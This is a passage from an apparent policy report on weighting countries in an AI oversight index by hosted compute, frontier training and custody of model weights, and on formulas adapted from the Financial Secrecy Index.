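China's share is 15% in the cluster data and 10% in the import data. Possible reasons are patchy coverage and timing, since the import data are from a year later and the American share was rising. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because outsiders can see little of China's computing infrastructure. But missing clusters elsewhere inflate China's share, so undercounting Chinese chips doesn't necessarily make the share too low.

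The five invented countries illustrate how such differences affect an index. In the next table, A has the American shares from the two datasets and B has the Chinese shares. All other shares, including all the training shares, are invented.

| Country | Oversight score | Share, import data | Share, cluster data | Share, training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 72% | 75% | 85% |
| B | 50 | 10% | 15% | 15% |
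| C | 70 | 12% | 7% | 0% |
| D | 20 | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| E | 90 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Weighted average** | | **43.4** | **43.0** | **41.5** |

The choice of measure barely changes the weighted average, because A has by far the largest weight under every measure. It matters much more for the smaller host states. On the import data, a ten-point reform in C adds 1.2 points to the average and the same reform in B adds 1.0, so C is the slightly better target. On the cluster data, the reform adds 1.5 points in B and only 0.7 in C. If only training counts, reform in C or D adds nothing.

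Dropping country D is the most serious of these changes because D has the weakest rules. A 6% share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 1.2 million, about as much as Anthropic had. A country with that much compute could train a frontier model even if no one there had done so yet.

### Smuggled and undisclosed chips

American export controls bar the sale of the most advanced chips to China, and smugglers have found ways round them. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers approached the total from two sides. They first added up alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false claims and for cases that no one had detected. The result was about 530,000. The other calculation multiplied the number of black-market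 sellers in China by the volume each one handled, and gave about 700,000. (The combined median is above the midpoint because both estimates have a long upper tail.)

Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. The researchers assume that between 10% and 80% of diverted compute has been detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This assumption is little more than an educated guess. Other estimates don't narrow the range much. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate, which built on some of the same work, was 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

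Chip counts and H100-equivalents are particularly easy to mix up in estimates of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips, which is close to Epoch AI's count of 466,000. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is in H100-equivalents, and it is higher because many of the chips are newer than the H100 and each counts for more than one.

Smuggling shifts compute from one country's total to another's but doesn't change the world total, because the designers had already sold the chips. If China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal and domestic sources, smuggling raises its share of the world's 20 million from 6% to 7.5% under the low estimate, 9% under the median, and 14% under the high estimate. This uncertainty alone is larger than the gap between the import and cluster data.

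However, an index-maker should not simply add 660,000 to a customs-based figure, because that figure may already include some smuggled chips. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An index based on Chinese records would include those servers in China's total, while one based on Malaysian records would leave most of them in Malaysia's, giving a transit country too much weight.

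Undisclosed clusters are harder to correct for because there are no known cases to extrapolate from. One possible check is to estimate how much compute a country's AI industry must be using. ChinaTalk first counted China's chips, including those it rents abroad, and reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026. A ChinaTalk colleague then estimated the compute required for China's chatbots, surveillance systems and training runs, and independently reached nearly the same number.

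The agreement offers limited reassurance because it depends on an assumed utilization rate. The colleague estimated that China needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that 20% of the stock was in use at any time, which gives a total of 2.8 million. The total would be 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%. The author considers 10–30% plausible and acknowledges that the match could be luck. For a country as closed as China, an index should publish a range of hosted shares and report whether its main findings hold at both ends.

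### Which measure to use, and when to update it

Since no measure suits every purpose, the choice should follow from the kind of risk the index is tracking.

| Purpose | Recommended measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General weight for all countries | Chips located in the country, from import data | More than half of the compute may not be frontier work |
| Accidents in training and testing | Compute used by frontier developers, or training compute until national figures exist | Closed models often have no estimate |
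| Large-scale misuse of running models | Chips located in the country | Says little about which models run on them |
| Influence over the companies that control chips | Chips owned by the country's companies | Ignores where the chips are |
| Weakest-link risks | Size of the country's largest sites, in H100-equivalents | Secret sites |

Import data make the best general weight because they are collected in roughly the same way for every country and cover chips that run models as well as chips that train them. Training compute is closer to the idea of frontier activity but gives most countries a weight of zero, so it should appear beside import data as an alternative. Averaging the two would hide where they disagree and make it unclear what a 10% share was a share of.

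Weakest-link risks depend on whether a country passes the capacity threshold, which its largest sites show better than its total compute. The median estimate of smuggled chips equals xAI's stock at the end of 2025, but chips scattered among hundreds of buyers could not train a frontier model as xAI's can. The threshold needs regular review because the compute at the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

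Stale data are a bigger problem here than in most national indices. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of the compute in place at the end of a year was added during it. Suppose country B starts with 15% of the world's stock but receives only 8% of new chips. Its share falls to about 13% after three months, 12% after six and 10% after a year. An index that still used the original figure would by then give B about 50% too much weight. Growth in new supply may be slowing a little, to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 by You's figures in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, but that is still fast enough to make annual data misleading.

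Updating every six months is sensible for shares based on located or owned chips. Quarterly updates would mostly track noise, because a two-point change is well within the uncertainty from smuggling alone, and the delay between sale and installation can last a quarter or more. Training shares can be updated yearly, because a single large run can distort a shorter period and estimates for closed models tend to arrive late. A new site above the weakest-link threshold should prompt an immediate revision.

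The dates of the underlying data matter more than the date of the index. Epoch AI updated its import data in November 2026 but had last updated its cluster data in March, so an index that mixed them could compare recent figures for one country with older figures for another. Its makers should print the date of the data beside each share and recalculate earlier editions whenever the estimates change. They should also report how much of any change in the score comes from the weights. In the table of five countries, switching from the cluster data to the import data raises the world average from 43.0 to 43.4 without any change in a country's laws.

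## Locating developers and the custody of model weights

The location of a data centre determines which government can inspect the building, tax its operator or cut off its power, but not who decides what the chips do. Suppose a developer in country A rents a data centre in country D to train a model. Managers in A choose how to train the model, which safety tests it must pass and when to release it. D supplies land and electricity, but counting chips by location would attribute the whole training run to D.

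*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), points out that a country hosting a data centre doesn't automatically control the models that companies train there, and that a local copy soon falls behind unless the provider keeps updating it. Its examples are a Microsoft data centre in Kenya and one that OpenAI's cloud partners build in the United Kingdom. OpenAI's security policy for its foreign partnerships also leaves decisions about access and deployment with the company. According to OpenAI, nobody gets access to its models without its direct approval, and it assesses the risks of each new model before deployment because some may not suit certain locations.

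The host country still has some power. Phillips-Robins and co-authors argue that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and bargain with a company that has sunk money into its territory.

That is a good reason to keep compute in the hosted share. But to steal a model, a thief has to reach a copy of its weights, and that copy may be in neither the developer's country nor the country where the model was trained. An index-maker therefore needs to know where the chips are, where the developer makes its decisions and where copies of its models are stored.

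### Which country a developer belongs to

For most developers, every reasonable test gives the same country. Google DeepMind is hard to place, since it is a London laboratory with an American parent company.

| Test | Result for Google DeepMind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | UK for the laboratory, US for the parent | Depends on which company in the group counts |
| Place of incorporation | UK for the laboratory, US for the parent | A company can change it with paperwork |
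| Research staff | Both countries | Researchers may not decide what the company releases |
| Seat of release decisions | Probably the US | Outsiders can rarely see who decides |

The last result is only probable because the parent can overrule its laboratory, but that doesn't show how often it does so.

Existing studies differ on which country to assign Google DeepMind to. Schwab and colleagues go by headquarters and list the United Kingdom among the jurisdictions without a frontier developer, which implies that they credit Google DeepMind's models to its American parent. The *Global Index for AI Safety* counts the laboratory's safety grade toward the United Kingdom.

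Schwab and colleagues ask whether a country can regulate at the point where a developer sets a model's capabilities. Countries without a frontier developer, they argue, have to govern models from elsewhere, made by companies they cannot license or tax. This describes the United Kingdom poorly. Parliament can tax a London subsidiary and could require its staff to test models before handing them over, although it would struggle to stop the parent company from releasing a model in California. The United Kingdom therefore merits partial credit.

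Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, asks how a government can ensure the safety of models that companies train within its territory and of models from companies headquartered there. Regulators have good reason to cover both, since overlapping rules leave fewer gaps. An index, however, has to divide the credit for a model between the country where it was trained and the country where its developer is headquartered, as it does between countries for jointly trained models.

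Suppose country A's developers account for 80% of the world's frontier training and country C's for 2%, but a laboratory in C with a parent company in A carried out 10 of A's 80 percentage points. Crediting the parent leaves the shares at 80% and 2%. Splitting the credit equally gives 75% and 7%. Crediting the laboratory gives 70% and 12%, which makes C's share six times as high as when the parent is credited.

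In principle, it is best to assign a developer to the country where it makes its release decisions, because that country's government is best placed to stop a dangerous release. When nobody outside the company knows where those decisions are made, the parent company's headquarters is a sensible default. If a laboratory has its own management and a large research staff in a different country from its parent, as Google DeepMind does, an equal split between the two countries is appropriate. The country of incorporation should determine the assignment only when everything else is unknown.

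### How much training makes a developer a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues take their threshold from California's frontier AI law, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They treat France and Canada as boundary cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies below the threshold.

Other laws use different compute thresholds or add further conditions. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, but lets the developer argue otherwise. South Korea uses 10^26 but also requires that the model be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would face the EU's stricter rules but fall outside South Korea's. If an index used the EU's figure, France or Canada might gain a frontier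 developer even if no one there trained a new model.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less selective as training runs grow. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations, below California's threshold. He thought a run of 2 × 10^29 operations was possible by 2030. The threshold would then be one two-thousandth of the largest run, and developers far behind the leaders could exceed it. He notes that governments intend to raise such thresholds so that they cover only a few systems.

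An index could instead set the threshold at a fraction of the largest known training run, for example a tenth. The threshold would then rise as the largest runs grow, but a country's developer could stop counting as frontier just because someone elsewhere trained a bigger model, even though its own model was as dangerous as before. For catastrophic risk, the fixed threshold of 10^26 is safer, with a review whenever it starts to include models that nobody considers dangerous.

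The exact threshold has little effect on the weighted average. If ten runs use 10^27 operations each, a developer just below the threshold, at 9 × 10^25, would add less than 1% to the total. But the threshold determines whether a country appears to have a frontier developer at all, so an index should name the near misses. Missing the threshold doesn't make France or Canada a non-host state, since each could still host a meaningful amount of compute or copies of other countries' models.

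### Where the copies are

A chip or a group of linked chips must hold a model's weights in memory to answer a user's question. A developer that runs its model on chips in another country therefore has to put a copy of the weights there. It may run the model abroad because it needs the capacity, because chips near users respond faster, or because customers want their data processed in their own country.

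*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in chips' memory, describes how serving a model to users spreads its weights across rented chips, shared data centres and distant locations. The weights also stay the same through millions of requests, which gives a thief a stable target. Training tends to be more concentrated, because large runs work best when the chips are close together.

OpenAI's customer help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* provides some of the best public evidence about copies of model weights abroad. Eligible business and university customers can require OpenAI to run its models for them only on chips in one of three regions, which are the United States, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Europe (the European Economic Area and Switzerland). In the UAE, the option covers the GPT-5.6 family. Since a model cannot run without its weights, OpenAI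 must have copies of those models' weights in the country.

The list has changed quickly. A January 2026 update to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) offered only the United States and Europe. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* reports that when the UAE was added, the option there covered only GPT-5.2. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page listed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. An index that recorded custody once a year would have missed most of these changes.

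The help page has three limits as a source on custody:

- It gives no country for the European copies, which could be in any of 31.
- It covers only places where OpenAI promises to keep the processing. The company may run models in other countries without offering customers a guarantee.
- It doesn't identify the buildings.

OpenAI stores customers' chats and files in ten regions, including India and Japan, but storing a conversation doesn't require a copy of the model. An index-maker who used the list of storage regions to locate model weights would credit several countries with weights that may not be there.

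The Emirati copies may not be in Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building near Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and other partners. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, but in late October it was unclear how far work had progressed, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). As with compute, an index should count only working sites.

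Ownership is no better as a guide to where weights are held. MGX, an Emirati fund, has invested in Stargate's planned data centres in the United States, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE project*. That investment doesn't bring any weights to the UAE. Chinese developers rent about a fifth of their compute abroad, by ChinaTalk's estimate, so copies of their models may be in countries that own none of those models.

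War can also move copies of the weights. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. By September the UAE was reportedly redesigning the AI campus whose first phase is Stargate as a network of smaller sites, some of them underground. Each site needs its own power and cooling, according to The National. Dispersal protects the computers against missiles, but if each site also holds copies of the weights, guards have more places to watch.

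### Why there is no public register

Developers have a reason not to publish where they store their weights, since the list would help thieves. It would also be hard to maintain, because a developer can add or delete copies as demand changes. Public trackers can't provide this information either. Epoch AI can estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but its data don't show which models either one holds.

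Governments could confidentially collect information on where model weights are stored. Belfield proposed that they build on existing requirements by auditing large data centres and receiving regular reports on how operators use them. Regulators could then publish how many frontier models have copies in each country, without naming the sites. Until they do, index-makers have to rely on what developers tell their customers, and should label the presence of weights in each country as documented, probable or unknown.

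Turning those records into national shares also requires choosing how to divide credit for a model hosted in several countries. Suppose there are three frontier models, each counted equally. One is hosted only in country A, another in A and C, and the third in A, C and D. If host countries split the credit for each model equally, D gets a third of one model, or 11% of world custody. If they split it by how much of the model's computing each country does, and D does 2% of the third model's, D gets only 0.7%.

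The equal split fits theft better, because security against theft depends on the least protected location. The amount of computing matters more for misuse, but the compute part of the hosted share already accounts for it.

### How well developers protect the copies

In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, proposed five levels of security for model weights. A developer at level 3 could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping the most capable states would require level 5. That September, Belfield wrote that no company had reached level 3.

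RAND's report has influenced developers since then, but not always in ways outsiders can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one company that had based its security plans on RAND's recommendations. The company promised to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state actors, and eventually for states, once its models showed certain dangerous abilities. It scored 0% on the criterion for containing the weights because it set no measurable standard for doing so.

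The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, roughly RAND's level 3, while others have made no public commitment. A commitment is weaker evidence of protection than an independent inspection. Better protection for buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years, and *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still ranked defence against the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in the field.

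As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights. This is weak evidence that no theft has occurred, because a thief would have little reason to announce it and the victim might not notice.

How well a country protects its copies of model weights should affect its oversight score, not its custody share. If C guards its copies well, it still has them, and reducing its share as well would reward C twice for the same precautions.

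### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them or control who runs them, so no country has custody of them in any useful sense. The consequences resemble those of theft, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a stolen model might come without the precautions a developer takes before an open release.

Open-weight models are too capable to leave out of the scores. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that they trail the frontier by about four months on average. If that holds for dangerous abilities as well as general ones, guarding a closed model delays public access to a comparable one by only about four months. The lag could vary widely around that average, though, and a developer might remove the most dangerous abilities before publishing the weights.

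An index could count open models by giving every country an equal share of their custody. If open models made up 20% of the world's frontier models, each of the five invented countries would get 4 points, including E, which has no developer and no frontier compute. E's share would be accurate in the sense that anyone there can download the models, but this method would make every country a host state.

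Leaving open models out of the custody count creates a worse problem. Suppose B has 12% of the world's compute, 18% of its training and 15% of its custody, for an average of 15%. If B's developers published all their weights, B's custody share would fall to zero and its average to 10%. The index would then show B as a smaller source of risk, even though its developers had given up control of the weights.

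A better rule is to keep crediting custody of an open model to the developer's country while the model is near the frontier, and to show that amount separately. This is a convention, since the copies could be anywhere, but the developer's country was the last place where someone could have stopped the release. The compute part of the hosted share will include countries that run the model on a large scale.

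### A hosted share in three parts

The simplest way to combine the three measures is to weight each by a third. The next table does this for the five countries. Its figures are invented and replace those in the earlier comparison of compute data.

| Country | Oversight score | Compute | Training | Custody | Hosted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 50 | 12% | 18% | 15% | 15% |
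| C | 70 | 16% | 2% | 12% | 10% |
| D | 20 | 12% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| E | 90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Weighted average** | | **43.6** | **42.4** | **44.5** | **43.5** |

For example, D's hosted share is (12 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 5%. The weighted average of 43.5 in the case for weighting countries uses these shares.

If only training counted, D would have no weight in the index. It has 12% of the compute and holds copies of other countries' models, but it has no developer of its own. Raising its oversight score from 20 to 80 would add 3 points to the three-part average but would not change the average based on training.

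Weighting the three parts equally is a convention, and no evidence shows that they matter equally. The average is not very sensitive to this choice. It stays between 43.2 and 43.8 if any one part counts for half and the others for a quarter each. D's share varies more, from 3.75% when training counts for half to 6.75% when compute does, so index publishers should report the three parts beside the total.

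The training part of the score should credit the country where the developer makes its decisions, because the compute part already records where the chips are. A stand-alone measure of training should instead credit the country where the run takes place. If a developer in country A trains a model in country D, the run adds to A's training score and D's compute score, and also to D's custody score while the weights remain there.

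Double counting happens when the same data supply two parts of the index. An index-maker with no information on custody might assume that copies of the weights are wherever the chips are. D's custody share would then rise from 3% to 12%. Its hosted share would rise from 5% to 8%, because compute would make up two-thirds of the index. If custody data are that poor, it is more honest to use only compute and training, weighted equally, and to say so.

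Companies can also change the figures without changing what they do. Suppose the index locates developers by place of incorporation, and those responsible for half of A's training (40% of the world total) move their registered offices to E but keep their staff, chips and weights in A. E's hosted share rises from 0% to 13.3%, A's falls to 56.7%, and the weighted average rises from 43.5 to 50.2 because E has very good rules. If training were the only measure, the average would rise from 42.4 to 62.4.

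Using three parts limits the damage, and locating a developer where its release decisions are made prevents most of it. An index-maker should move a developer to another country only with evidence that its senior decision-makers have moved too. A developer could also avoid the frontier threshold of 10^26 operations by dividing its training into smaller stages, so the test should add up all the compute that went into the finished model, including any stages that a subsidiary or partner carried out.

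## Combining a country's hosted share with its oversight score

A ranking needs one number per country, so the index-maker has to combine the hosted share and the oversight score. The Financial Secrecy Index has combined a similar pair since 2009. Its secrecy score corresponds to the oversight gap, and its scale weight corresponds to the hosted share. It is the best precedent available because its publisher documents every step and European Commission researchers have audited the statistics.

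### How the Financial Secrecy Index works

The Tax Justice Network's *Financial Secrecy Index Methodology* (2025) groups more than 100 questions about a jurisdiction's laws into 20 secrecy indicators, such as banking secrecy, public records of who really owns companies and trusts, and automatic exchange of tax information with other countries. The secrecy score is the unweighted average of the 20 indicators and runs from 0 (no room for secrecy) to 100. The index covers 141 jurisdictions, up from 60 in 2009.

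The scale weight comes from sales of financial services to non-residents. For the 2022 edition, 111 jurisdictions had reported theirs to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the researchers estimated the other 30 from data on cross-border investments. The Cayman Islands' scale weight dropped sharply in that edition because its own figures had become available and were much lower than the researchers' earlier estimate. If an AI index estimates hosted shares from partial data, its weights will probably jump in the same way when actual figures replace the estimates.

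The Tax Justice Network explains the need for both numbers by comparing them to gun laws and gun sales. Lenient laws create a potential risk of mass shootings, while the actual risk depends on how many guns people buy under those laws. It combines the two numbers as

value = (secrecy score)³ × ∛(scale weight)

and then divides each jurisdiction's value by the sum of all the values. It treats the result as that jurisdiction's percentage of the world's financial secrecy.

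The cube root greatly reduces differences in size. Knobel and Michel report in *Switzerland has done little more than bare minimum to improve transparency* that the United States ranks first and Switzerland second in the 2026 edition, although Switzerland's scale weight is only 14% of the American one. The cube root of 0.14 is 0.52, so if the two countries had equal secrecy scores, Switzerland would count for about half as much as the United States rather than a seventh.

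The index once used a different formula. The results in Tax Research UK's *The Financial Secrecy Index* (2009) fit the square of the score multiplied by the full scale weight. The United Kingdom then had a score of 42 and 19.7% of the market, while Bermuda had a score of 92 and 1.4%. The UK's value was nearly three times Bermuda's. On the same data, today's formula would give Bermuda more than four times the UK's value.

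### Why not just multiply?

The obvious formula is score times scale weight. The Tax Justice Network gives three reasons for rejecting it:

- The secrecy score can range from 0 to 100, but the scale weight only from 0 to 1.
- A few jurisdictions have very large scale weights and most have tiny ones, so the product would follow size almost exactly and secrecy would hardly matter.
- The scale weights have to add up to 1, whereas the secrecy scores have no fixed total.

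Only the point about skewed sizes is a serious objection. The difference in ranges doesn't affect a product, since expressing scale in per cent would multiply every value by 100 and leave each jurisdiction's percentage of the total unchanged. The fixed total isn't a problem either, because every weighted average multiplies weights that add up to 1 by scores that don't.

Even the skew is a defect only if the index is meant to show more than where the activity is. If harm is proportional to volume, a ranking that mostly follows volume is correct. The Tax Justice Network also wants its index to draw attention to harmful laws, and a ranking that barely responds to laws would give governments little reason to change them.

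The Financial Secrecy Index was designed so that neither a jurisdiction's secrecy score nor its share of the world's cross-border financial services would dominate. Cobham, Janský and Meinzer (*The Financial Secrecy Index*, 2015) compared the top ten jurisdictions on each measure with the top ten on the combined index, using the 2013 edition. The ten most secretive, led by Samoa and Vanuatu, sold 0.07% of these services, while the ten largest sellers sold 80.4%. The top ten on the combined index sold 58.9%, and their average secrecy score was also between those of the other two groups.

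The Tax Justice Network also argues that highly secretive jurisdictions do harm beyond the business they handle themselves, because they push other jurisdictions to loosen their rules. The same could happen in AI if developers threatened to move to a lax host state. But no one has measured how strong this effect is in AI, and it is no particular reason to cube the score rather than square it.

### The formulas applied to five countries

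The next table applies three formulas to the five invented countries, using the oversight gap in place of the secrecy score. The last three columns give each country's percentage of the total.

| Country | Hosted share | Oversight gap | Gap × share | Gap² × share (as in 2009) | Gap³ × ∛share (current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60 | 74% | 76% | 42% |
| B | 15% | 50 | 13% | 11% | 14% |
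| C | 10% | 30 | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| D | 5% | 80 | 7% | 10% | 41% |
| E | 0% | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

E gets zero from any formula that multiplies by hosted share, whatever its rules are like.

Simple multiplication gives A a value of 42 (0.70 × 60) and D a value of 4 (0.05 × 80), out of a total of 56.5. The current formula gives A about 191,800 (60³ × ∛0.70) and D about 188,600 (80³ × ∛0.05), so their values are almost the same even though D has a fourteenth of A's activity.

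A and D nearly tie because the formula cubes the gap but takes the cube root of the share. A given ratio between two countries' gaps therefore offsets the ninth power of that ratio between their shares. D's gap is a third larger than A's, and (4/3)⁹ is 13.3, so A needs 13.3 times D's share to tie. It has 14 times. If D's oversight score were 19.5 instead of 20, D would rank first. A country with twice another's gap would rank higher even with 1/500 of the other's share.

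The same thing happens with real data. The Tax Justice Network's *Introducing the Real Estate Secrecy Index* (2026) applies the formula to the secrecy of property ownership and the size of each country's commercial property market. The United Kingdom has a market worth $1,534 billion and a secrecy score of 80, while the United Arab Emirates has a market worth $235 billion and a score of 100. The Emirates rank seventh with a value of 180,682, and the UK ranks eighth with 172,884. Multiplying market size by secrecy score would have given the UK more than five times the Emirates' value.

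### What each formula assumes about risk

Multiplying a country's oversight gap by its hosted share assumes that risk grows in proportion to both, which suits accidents and high-volume misuse. The five products add up to 56.5, which is the share-weighted average gap, or 100 minus the weighted oversight score of 43.5. Country A accounts for 74% of that gap.

In the current Financial Secrecy Index formula, the assumed harm rises steeply as rules get weaker but only slowly as activity grows. This is closer to the weakest-link view of risk, but it represents that view poorly because it has no capacity threshold. A sixth country with D's rules and 0.01% of the world's frontier activity would have a value of about 23,800, nearly twice C's, although C hosts a thousand times as much activity. If the share measured compute alone, 0.01% would be about 2,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by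 the end of 2025, a tiny fraction of what any leading developer had.

The choice of formula can also change which country a reformer should prioritize. Under simple multiplication, raising A's oversight score by ten points cuts the total by 12%, while the same reform in D cuts it by 0.9%. With the cube and cube root, the reductions are 18% and 14%. If the reform cost half as much in D as in A, a foundation seeking the largest reduction per dollar would choose A under the first formula and D under the second.

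The formula also changes the effect of errors in the data. If the makers overestimate a country's gap by 5%, cubing turns this into an overestimate of 16%. The oversight score involves more judgement than the hosted share, so the formula magnifies errors in the more subjective number. In its favour, the cube root shrinks errors in the share. China's share of compute could be between 6% and 14% because of uncertainty about smuggled chips. Under simple multiplication, China's value would be 133% higher at the top of that range than at the bottom. With the cube root, it would be 33% higher.

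Under the cube-root formula, the total depends on where borders are drawn, a problem that simple multiplication avoids. If A split into two equal countries with the same laws, their combined value would be 59% higher than A's, even though the risk had not changed. A bloc of 27 equal members with identical rules would count for nine times as much when scored separately as when scored together. An index-maker who uses a cube root must therefore decide what counts as one country, particularly in the European Union, where some AI rules apply across the bloc and others are national.

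### Countries that share a government

The Tax Justice Network faces this question over the United Kingdom and its overseas territories and crown dependencies, such as Bermuda and Jersey. London approves their laws and the Crown appoints key officials. Cobham and colleagues found that the UK ranked 21st by itself in 2013, but would have ranked far above every other jurisdiction if it had been counted together with its whole network. ABC Color's *La red de paraisos fiscales británicos resta a la UE 8.000 millones* (November 2026) reported a similar result from the Tax Justice Network's separate index of corporate tax havens. The UK ranked 19th by itself, but it and its network together accounted for 31% of the global risk.

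The group's scale weight is the sum of its members' weights. For the secrecy score, the Tax Justice Network lists four options. The next table shows how they would work if A's government controlled D's laws, using the current formula and two equally weighted indicators. A scores 60 for laws and 20 for enforcement, while D scores 10 and 30.

| How to score A and D as a group | Oversight gap | Percentage of world total |
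|---|---|---|
| Worst member's score on each indicator, then the average | 85 | 88% |
| Worst member's overall score | 80 | 85% |
| Simple average of the members | 70 | 80% |
| Average weighted by hosted share | 61 | 73% |

Scored separately, A and D together have 83%. Weighting by share therefore makes the pair look better just because the makers merged them. (With simple multiplication, a share-weighted average gives the pair exactly what its members would have had separately.)

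According to the Tax Justice Network, taking the worst score on each indicator is most consistent with its weakest-link approach. This is reasonable for finance, because a client can own a company in one territory through a trust in another and benefit from the weakest rule in each. AI developers can do this only in part. They could test models in one territory and store the weights in another, but a developer training a model in A doesn't benefit from D's weak laws unless those laws also cover A. Taking the worst of each would score the group as if all its activity took place in a nonexistent country with D's laws and A's enforcement. A better default is to use a share-weighted average with simple multiplication and print D's own score beside it.

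### What the Commission's audit found

The Financial Secrecy Index cubes its secrecy score to emphasise it, yet the ranking still follows size. Becker and Saisana (2018) showed this in *The JRC Statistical Audit of the Financial Secrecy Index 2018*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. They used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. It is the proportion of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree completely, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

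They compared the published formula with three alternatives, after putting both components of each alternative on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Formula | Correlation with size | Correlation with secrecy | Correlation with published ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score³ × ∛scale (published) | 0.69 | −0.05 | 1 |
| Score × scale | 0.88 | −0.24 | 0.81 |
| Score × log(scale) | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Average of score and log(scale) | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

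In the published ranking, a jurisdiction's place depended heavily on its size and had almost no relation to its secrecy score. The same formula has the opposite effect among the five invented countries, where D is the smallest host state but ranks second because its rules are weak.

The explanation is how widely each number varies. Secrecy scores range from 38 to 80, according to the Tax Justice Network's *Why do we include a scale weight in our index?*, so the highest score cubed is about nine times the lowest score cubed. Scale weights vary more than that even after taking the cube root. The UK's in 2013 (18.5%) was 1,850 times Anguilla's in 2022 (0.01%), and the cube root of that ratio is about 12. Among the four invented host states, the largest share is only 14 times the smallest, which the cube root reduces to 2.4 times, while the largest cubed gap is 19 times the smallest. The balance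 between size and rules in a formula therefore depends on the data, so the index-maker has to check it on the actual figures and again when new host states appear.

A correlation across all jurisdictions can also hide how the formula affects a few of them. Becker and Saisana found that six jurisdictions, including Panama, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, were in the top 30 because of their high secrecy scores. The Emirates ranked ninth overall but 40th by size.

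Becker and Saisana did not recommend any of the formulas. They thought simple multiplication was the most suitable if secrecy is treated as a quantity to add up across countries, though the results would measure little more than size. The logarithm balances the two components but badly distorts the real differences in size. The Tax Justice Network kept its formula, partly as a compromise between these aims and partly to avoid disrupting the ranking.

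Logarithms have a further drawback for an AI index. Many countries host no frontier activity, and zero has no logarithm, so the makers would have to invent a small share for a country like E. That arbitrary number could decide whether A or D ranks first. Suppose the makers rescale the logarithms from 0 for E to 10 for A, then multiply by a tenth of the gap. If they give E a share of 0.1%, A scores 60 and D scores 48. If they give it 0.001%, A still scores 60 but D scores 61.

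### Tiers, or two numbers side by side

An index-maker can also keep the two numbers separate. The IMF keeps a list of jurisdictions whose financial sectors are important enough to require regular assessment. Being on the list doesn't mean that a country regulates badly. An AI index could similarly use hosted share to decide how often to review each country, for example every year for host states above 5% and every three years for other countries. This would suit index-makers who lack the resources to research every country in equal depth.

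Tiers can also include the oversight score. If the top tier is for countries with at least 5% of frontier activity and an oversight score below 50, it contains A and D. This avoids claiming that one is worse than the other, which their near-tie hardly supports. But tiers exaggerate small differences at the boundary. B, which scores exactly 50, would join the top tier if it scored one point lower. D would drop out if training counted for half of the hosted share, because its share would fall to 3.75%.

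Becker and Saisana recommended publishing the two components on a chart instead of multiplying them. In the 2018 data, larger financial centres tended to be less secretive (correlation −0.52), so no single ranking could agree well with both components. On a chart, readers can find both the very large jurisdictions and the very secretive ones.

If one country has both a larger share and a larger gap than another, every sensible formula will rank it as the bigger source of risk. A therefore ranks above B, C and E, B ranks above C and E, and C and D each rank above E. That settles seven of the ten pairs. The other three are D against A, B and C, so the formulas can disagree only about where D ranks.

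A chart makes a weaker headline than a ranking. Becker and Saisana accepted that a single number would be "irresistible" to some users and might work better in a campaign. They suggested that anyone who publishes one add reports on any jurisdiction that enters the top 30 under an alternative formula, which in 2018 meant 16 more. Cobham and colleagues advise researchers to choose the number that fits their question. Someone judging the risk of dealing with a particular jurisdiction may need the secrecy score alone, while someone following global change may need the weighted index.

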